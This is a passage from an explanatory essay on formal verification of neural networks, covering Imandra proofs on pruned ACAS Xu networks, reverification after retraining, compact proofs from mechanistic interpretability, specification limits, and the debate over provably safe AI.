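They also gave Imandra two lemmas, that ReLU(x) = x if x ≥ 0 and that ReLU(x) = 0 if x ≤ 0, and stopped it from expanding the definition of ReLU, which would have split every neuron into two cases straight away. With the lemmas, Imandra uses the value of a ReLU only once it has established the sign of the sum. Its standard simplifier then proved φ1 for a reduced network in under a minute and a half.

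Real-valued weights caused a further problem. A function in Imandra must return values of a single type, and the function that returns the weights also returns the numbers of rows and columns, so these became real numbers too. Imandra accepts a recursive definition only if it can prove that the recursion ends, which is harder when the counter is a real number. Desmartin and colleagues solved this by defining a function that rounds down to an integer and proving several lemmas about it.

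In a companion paper, Desmartin and colleagues also tried records, which can hold integer dimensions alongside real weights, but operations on whole matrices became recursive again and produced many cases. None of the ACAS Xu tests that had finished using functions finished using records.

The part of the library that uses lists is not connected to the part that uses functions. To apply a theorem about networks stored as lists to a network stored as functions, someone would first have to prove that the two versions compute the same outputs.

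### Results for pruned networks

Even with matrices as functions, Imandra could not handle the full ACAS Xu networks. Desmartin and colleagues pruned them, removing the 90% of weights with the smallest absolute values. This made the problems easier but also changed what the networks do. The following table compares the pruned networks, with real-valued weights, to the results that Katz and colleagues obtained for the full ones:

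| Property | Pruned: violated | Pruned: holds | Pruned: unsettled | Full: violated | Full: holds | Full: unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 41 | 4 |
| φ2 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| φ3 | 39 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| φ4 | 36 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

All 42 full networks that Katz and colleagues tested on φ3 satisfy it, but at least 39 of the pruned ones violate it. Properties φ5, φ6 and φ9 apply to one network each, and all three hold for the full network but fail for the pruned one. Across all ten properties, Imandra settled 108 questions about pruned networks with real weights, and 105 of the answers were violations. The experiment shows that Imandra can find counterexamples in small networks, but it contains very few proofs.

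A proof about a pruned network would be useful to an engineer who plans to deploy it. But any further change to the weights can change the result. For example, the pruned network for φ10 satisfies the property with real weights but violates it after conversion to integers.

The results of Katz and colleagues in this table come from their own paper because the comparison by Desmartin and colleagues contains errors. It repeats the φ2 results for φ3, including the running times, and lists 32 proofs instead of 42 for φ4. It also lists four unsettled cases for φ2 that Katz and colleagues do not report. For each of the first four properties, the counts for pruned networks add up to one fewer than the number of full networks tested. The text gives a time limit of five minutes, but the caption gives five hours. Five hours is more plausible, since the proof of φ10 took 637 seconds.

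Desmartin and colleagues remark that Imandra was orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the specialised solver, was on the full networks. For φ9, Imandra took 109 seconds and Reluplex 99,634, but Imandra found a violation in a network with a tenth of the weights, while Reluplex proved the property for the full network. For φ10, both tools found proofs, Imandra in 637 seconds and Reluplex in 19,944. The networks still differed in size, so even this comparison is weak evidence about the tools.

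### What survives retraining

The original ACAS Xu study shows why engineers might have to repeat a proof. Katz and colleagues found an input for which one network violated φ8 and gave a different output from the lookup table it was meant to replace. They wrote that retraining would address this. The same network had passed φ3 and φ4, and those proofs would no longer apply once its weights changed.

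A structural theorem remains true after retraining, but someone has to check that the new network still satisfies Q1. For the monotonicity theorem, this means checking the sign of every weight, which takes less time than running the network on a handful of inputs. Causal transformers, and layers that are monotone whatever their weights, don't need to be rechecked after retraining.

For reachability, the simplest option is to run the verifier again. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove φ1. The best current tools resolve every ACAS Xu query within two minutes, but proofs can still take a long time for larger networks or for properties that compare two runs.

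If the weights have changed only slightly, the old proof may still be enough. The bound calculated above for network B covers every change of up to 0.01 per weight, so the engineer does not need to rerun the verifier after such a change.

After larger changes, a verifier can reuse part of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method that keeps the tree of cases from the earlier proof and starts from those cases instead of searching for new ones. Network B shows how this can help. Suppose retraining changes the output weight on h2 from −1 to −c, where c is positive. The old proof split on h1. If h1 is inactive, the output is −c·h2, which is at most 0. If h1 is active, the linear lower bound on h2 gives

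output ≤ (1 − 3cα)·x1 + (2 − cα)·x2 − 1 + 2cα

For c of at least 1/3, choosing α = 1/(3c) gives a maximum of 4/3, as before. For c between 1/4 and 1/3, choosing α = 1 gives 2 − 2c, which is at most 1.5. The old split therefore proves the property for every c of at least 1/4. For smaller c the property is false, because the network returns 2 − 2c at (1, 1), which is more than 1.5.

A verifier that reuses the old tree does not have to search again for good splits. On network B, it would avoid splitting on h2 first, which did not improve the bound at all. It still has to compute new bounds for every case, and may have to split further if they are too weak. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* mathematically describes a class of changes for which reuse gives the greatest possible speed-up. In this class, only the weights of the last layer may change, and the square root of the sum of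 the squared changes must stay below a limit. The paper leaves bounds for its complete method under arbitrary network changes to future work.

Finding suitable new weights is harder than checking them. An engineer who wants to repair φ8 without losing φ3 and φ4 needs weights for which all three properties hold on every permitted input. Wurm places this kind of repair problem one level above ∃ℝ, because solving it means deciding whether some weights work for all inputs. In practice, engineers retrain the network and then run the verifier on the result, and the first attempt may fail.

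## The argument that the distinction matters, and the objections

The word "verified" suggests that someone has checked a network and found it safe to rely on. Both kinds of proof support narrower conclusions than that. The argument for spelling them out has four premises:

A proof supports only claims about the networks and inputs it covers. A reachability proof covers one set of weights and a stated set of inputs. A structural proof covers a whole class of networks, but it establishes only what follows from the condition that defines the class. People who rely on a network being called "verified" often need a different guarantee, such as correct behaviour on all realistic inputs or after an update.

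If these are true, anyone who reports a verification should state which kind of property they proved, of which network and over which inputs.

### How well the premises hold up

A proof that network B returns at most 1.5 on the unit square establishes nothing about the point (2, 2) or about a network with other weights, which would each need another proof. But proofs can provide statistical evidence about inputs they don't cover. On Kaulen's benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026, for example, a verifier proved for 66% of 10,000 test images that one network's label was correct and stayed correct under small changes to the image. If those images are a random sample, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the same should be true of roughly two-thirds of new images from the same source. This estimate does not identify which new images are safe, and it may be wrong for images from a different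 camera.

The inputs in a reachability proof need not be close together. The ACAS Xu property φ1 leaves both angles free, and a specification could cover every input that the network accepts. In practice, such specifications are limited by the time a verifier needs and the difficulty of saying what the network should do on every input.

A structural theorem can also be more informative than the third premise suggests, because its condition can be very demanding. For example, a verifier's soundness theorem applies to every network for which the verifier returns "proved", and it concludes that the network has the verified property, however strong that property is. But someone has to run the verifier to find out whether a network meets this condition. Conditions that people can check at a glance, such as causal masking, tend to have modest consequences.

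The premise about what people need is empirical, and it is truer of some users than others. The engineers of the car in a crosswind needed a controller that stays within 1.25 of a simple formula, and a verifier can prove that it does. Someone who sorts photographs needs correct labels for pictures not yet taken. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a measured 6% difference in accuracy when the system includes camera noise and image processing, which a proof about the network alone leaves out.

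Even the identity of the verified network can be unclear, because verifiers usually read an ONNX copy of it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is no translation from that copy back to the original program. Most publications assume that the guarantee also holds for the original. ONNX also has no formal semantics, and its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition. A useful report would therefore identify the file. For network B, it might state that this file, computed without rounding, returns at most 1.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, since "We verified network B" omits the limit, the region and the arithmetic.

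### Whether the distinction is only verbal

A critic could call the distinction purely verbal, because any reachability claim becomes a structural one when Q1 is "F is this particular network". Any difference that matters must then lie in how people prove the two kinds of claim.

The same property can sometimes be proved by more than one method, so Desmartin and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the choice of property determines the choice of proof method. For example, "Network A is monotone" is a claim about one network, and a solver could settle it by comparing two copies of that network. But anyone can also prove it by checking that A's six weights are non-negative and applying the monotonicity theorem.

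A better account comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, who divide a proof about a trained network into two parts. One is a computation C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem about all networks M of the relevant architecture:

for all M: C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M

Running C on the trained network then gives a lower limit on that network's accuracy. Most of the proofs in the earlier sections fit this pattern. Interval bound propagation combines a soundness theorem with a table of ranges, and the short proof that network A is monotone combines a theorem with a check of six signs.

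The theorem is the same length whether the network has ten weights or ten billion, but the computation grows with the network. Checking signs takes one step per weight, while branch and bound may need up to 2^n cases for n neurons. Gross and colleagues ignore the length of the theorem because a list of the weights alone would be much longer.

So the critic is right about the claims, but the two parts of a proof still involve different work. A person or an AI system has to find the theorem only once, while the computation has to be rerun whenever the weights change and may give a worse result.

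### Structure inside trained networks

The structural theorems discussed so far rely on conditions that designers impose or that anyone can read off the weights. Training produces millions of numbers with no obvious pattern, so it may not leave any structure a proof could use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such structure by working out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross and colleagues tested whether such findings can shorten a proof.

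They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, and no biases or fully connected layers. On average, the transformers get 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right. Another 604 transformers handled sequences of other lengths.

Gross and colleagues examined one transformer closely and then confirmed their findings on the other 150. From the last position, the transformer attends to all four numbers. It gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of the last number, and then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44. With the input (12, 40, 7, 38), 40 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, and 92% of the total. The input (39, 39, 40, 39) is harder,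 because 40 gets only about 53% and the three copies of 39 share the rest.

A proof that ignores all this has to try every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The next proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

To show that these are enough, we fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer. The transformer prefers the right answer if a certain sum, with one term for each of the four numbers, is positive. (Position affects the terms slightly, so the full proof assumes the worst order.) In (12, 40, 7, 38), replacing both 12 and 7 with whichever has the lower term cannot raise the sum. This gives either (12, 40, 12, 38) or (7, 40, 7, 38), so if the transformer gets both of those right, it gets the original right too.

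This leaves up to 64³ combinations. To avoid checking them all, Gross and colleagues wrote 100 shorter proof strategies, which consider two of the numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else. For example, a number well below the largest gets very little attention, so a proof can assume that the transformer copies the most harmful such number and often still succeed.

Assuming the worst separately for each part of the network can be very wasteful. Suppose two quantities f and g both depend on y. When y = 1, f is −10 and g lies within 1 of 10. When y = 2, f is 10 and g lies within 1 of −10. The sum f + g never falls below −1, but adding the separate minima gives −10 − 11 = −21. The remedy is to move the average of g for each y into f. The first part is then always 0, the second is at least −1, and the limit is −1, which is exact. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff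 trick", and it doubled the accuracy that one of their short proofs could guarantee:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Knowing what the network had learned made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by another 25 points. The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some proofs treat attention scores as if they depended only on the number attended to, and these proofs gave tighter bounds for transformers in which that was closer to true.

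The guarantee has a different form from most reachability properties. It bounds the share of all inputs that the network gets wrong without identifying which ones, whereas a robustness proof covers every input in a small region. The bound is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a network performs overall.

Shorter proofs suffered from what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never fits exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. A simple approximation of the finished table has a small error, but calculating the table is part of the work that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Approximating each matrix separately means allowing for the worst possible combination of errors, which made the bound on accuracy trivial. These matrices are 32 numbers wide, so multiplying two of them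 adds up 32 errors at a time. If the signs are random, the sum is typically about 6 times a single error, but the worst case is 32 times. By this rough calculation, the worst case exceeds the typical one by a factor of almost 200 after three multiplications.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical case. These might be very useful, but unlike a proof, they would not rule out the bad cases.

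Later work has extended the method to other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. It converts rival explanations of these networks into proofs, and judges its own explanation better because that explanation yields tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies fully connected ReLU layers, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues lack, and gives a formal proof of how such a layer helps add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations because they measure both accuracy and simplicity.

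All of these proofs need a person to understand the network and write the theorem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove this bottleneck with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first one using a single list of features. One general theorem would then cover any network that has a crosscoder. The proof goes through the layers by induction. If ε is the error of the description after one layer, the error after the next is at most

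K·ε + t

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and t is the new error that the description makes there. With K = 3 and t = 0.1 in every layer, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 within four layers.

The paper tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for single fully connected layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the leading feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% and increased reconstruction error by only 20%. This is promising, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous.

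Network verifiers can also help find structure. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to extract smaller circuits from image networks, with a proof that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs.

The evidence so far shows that training sometimes leaves usable structure, but not that large networks have enough of it for a proof. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and a proof needs exact numbers.

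### The specification problem

Another objection is that verifiers work but don't prove anything worth having. For example, shifting a picture of a white shirt on a black background by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which takes the picture out of any ε-ball of ordinary size. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that balls around reference images may not contain any of the test data. Desmartin and colleagues list the limited scope of ε-balls and poor scaling as the two main weaknesses of robustness verification.

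Cordeiro and colleagues trace the problem to what they call the data manifold, the inputs a network will receive in use. For a network that labels photographs, these are a tiny part of all possible pixel grids. A specification should cover all of them and need not cover anything else, but in most cases nobody can define them mathematically. Researchers therefore put a small ball around each training example and hope that together the balls approximate the manifold.

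Limiting a specification to realistic inputs suits normal operation better than security, because an attacker can choose inputs that would never occur naturally. A specification that covers only realistic photographs would leave out the cases that matter most to a defender.

One answer is that ε-balls are still useful for finding faults. If a verifier finds a wrong label inside a small ball, the network has mislabelled an image that a person might not be able to tell from the original, which almost anyone would consider a fault. A proof that the ball contains no such image is much less useful, because the network may still fail on another photograph.

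Researchers have also proposed defining regions by which neurons are active. A neural activation pattern lists which neurons must be active and which inactive, and the specification covers every input that produces the pattern. In network B, the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive" covers part of the unit square, and the output there is never negative. Such a region can be much larger than a ball and contain images nobody has collected. But the region depends on the weights, so retraining changes it, and the pattern may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

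Part of the difficulty has been the specification language. Besides the limit of one network per query, Cordeiro and colleagues complained in 2025 that VNN-LIB had no formal syntax or semantics and needed a couple of thousand lines for a robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics. It also had no way to refer to a data set, so a user who wanted to check a ball around each of a million images had to generate every query separately. Version 2.0 addresses several of these complaints. Ladner and colleagues report that it has a formal grammar and strict types, and that VNN-COMP aims to use it exclusively from next year. The higher-level languages Vehicle and CAISAR can connect a specification directly to a data set.

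A better specification language makes it easier to write down what one wants, but it cannot define a shirt. Even where a definition exists, there may still be a gap between it and the numbers the network receives, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. They give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which engineers encode as 0 and 1 respectively. To save time, engineers usually let the verifier consider every value in between, so it may report a counterexample at 0.97, which no real input can produce.

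Their proposed solution is a longer version of the two-part proof for the car. Let e be the function that turns real quantities into the network's inputs, u the function that turns its outputs back into decisions, and s the program that uses those decisions. The proof then has three steps:

P1(f)
for all g: P1(g) implies P2(u∘g∘e)
for all h: P2(h) implies P3(s(h))

Here f is the trained network, P1 is a property of its numerical inputs and outputs, P2 is a property stated in real quantities such as speeds and distances, and P3 is what the user wants from the whole program. A verifier checks the first line, and a theorem prover handles the other two, which have the structural form. No user needs to care about P1 for its own sake. P1 only has to be strong enough for the second line to hold and weak enough for the network to satisfy.

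This answer works well for controllers, where people can write P3 in terms of positions and speeds, as Daggitt and colleagues did for the car. It works poorly for image recognition, because if P3 is "the car stops for pedestrians", some step has to connect pedestrians to pixels, and that step needs the missing definition.

### What people have proved about language models

Some structural proofs apply to large language models, the networks that most people now use, so the objection that neither kind of proof covers them is too sweeping. The theorem about causal masking, for example, holds for transformers of every size. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) recommends a related approach through formal language theory, which studies the patterns that different types of abstract machine can recognise. Results from this field can show what an architecture can and cannot compute. They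 may show that a model cannot do a certain task reliably, but they are less likely to show that a particular trained model will behave well.

Reachability proofs have covered much less. The transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) certifies attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. Each certificate limits how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction when its input vectors change slightly.

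Ataei also found that attention is hard to verify because of its scores. Many researchers had blamed the softmax, the step that turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. Each score is a product of two vectors, the query from the current position and the key from another position. If the query stays fixed, the score is linear in the key, and an algorithm can compute the exact worst case in polynomial time. If both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. For text, a user may care only about swapping words from a given list, and Ataei's method solves that case exactly even when the query varies.

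His certificates come with a bound on their own error, which other verifiers for transformers lack. Without one, a weak result could mean either that the model is fragile or that the method is loose. Halving the permitted change roughly halves how far the output can move, but divides the error bound by about four. On every head, the certificates were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, usually by a factor of 4 to 20. They still do not combine into a certificate for the whole model, because each head's output passes through later nonlinear layers.

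*BEAVER* (2025) analyzes a single prompt instead of a set of inputs. It computes sound bounds on the probability that the model's response satisfies a given rule by adding up the probabilities of responses it has examined. Suppose the rule accepts only "yes", the model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to responses that the tool has not explored. The true probability then lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If the user requires at least 0.75, the tool must explore further to determine whether the model meets that threshold. This method can expose rare violations that sampling would probably miss. The result applies only to that prompt, so rewording it requires a new computation.

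As of late 2026, the published proofs about language models concern features of the architecture, parts of a model, or single prompts. None comes close to showing that a model never helps anyone build a weapon.

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers hope to prove claims of that sort anyway. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that guardrails meant to prevent harm will fail against a superintelligent adversary unless the harm is provably impossible. A human would write a specification, and a powerful AI would produce both a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark mentions a proof checker that is only 350 lines of Python.

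Tegmark proposes verifying ordinary code rather than verifying the weights of a large model directly. Machine learning would find the algorithm, and automated interpretability would then extract it as code. In a demonstration with Ziming Liu, a small network learned to add binary numbers, and an automatic method turned what it had learned into a Python program. He and Liu then proved in Dafny that the algorithm correctly adds numbers of any length.

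That proof applies only to the program, and the network might still differ from the program on some input, so the guarantee is useful only to someone who runs the program instead. For addition, the program can replace the network with no loss. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the developer of the testing library Hypothesis, argues that explicit software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People would then still have to use networks for some tasks and accept the risks.

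The same talk calls model weights completely intractable for formal tools, even at a few billion parameters. Size alone is a poor guide, because verifiers have handled networks with tens of millions of parameters when only a few inputs varied. But nobody has yet answered this objection with a proof about a large language model over a broad range of prompts. The talk also dismisses proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. That is too broad, since a proof with enough margin still holds under rounding.

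The deeper disagreement is about whether proofs can cover the world outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a safety proof should rest on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The proof for the car has this form, with four short equations as its world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology provide no such systems for the threats people worry about most. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that each product is safe for humans. Such a proof would need a model of how any molecule affects a human body.

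Dickson compares this with work on the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal tools to check part of the computer system that guided its landing. The check was worth doing, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely.

Omohundro answered that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to make proofs possible. He also described his aim more narrowly, as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak keys. Dickson also favours verifying code, so this narrower aim brings the two sides closer. AI systems have since become strong theorem provers, as Tegmark predicted, which helps with proofs about software. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and saw the main obstacles as modelling the world, measuring its current state and specifying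 harm.

One of Dickson's objections would remain even if someone solved all of those problems. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof applies to the system that answers. Even if the company published the proof and identified the exact weights file, the user would still have to trust that its servers run that file. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous inspection of the hardware and software, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.
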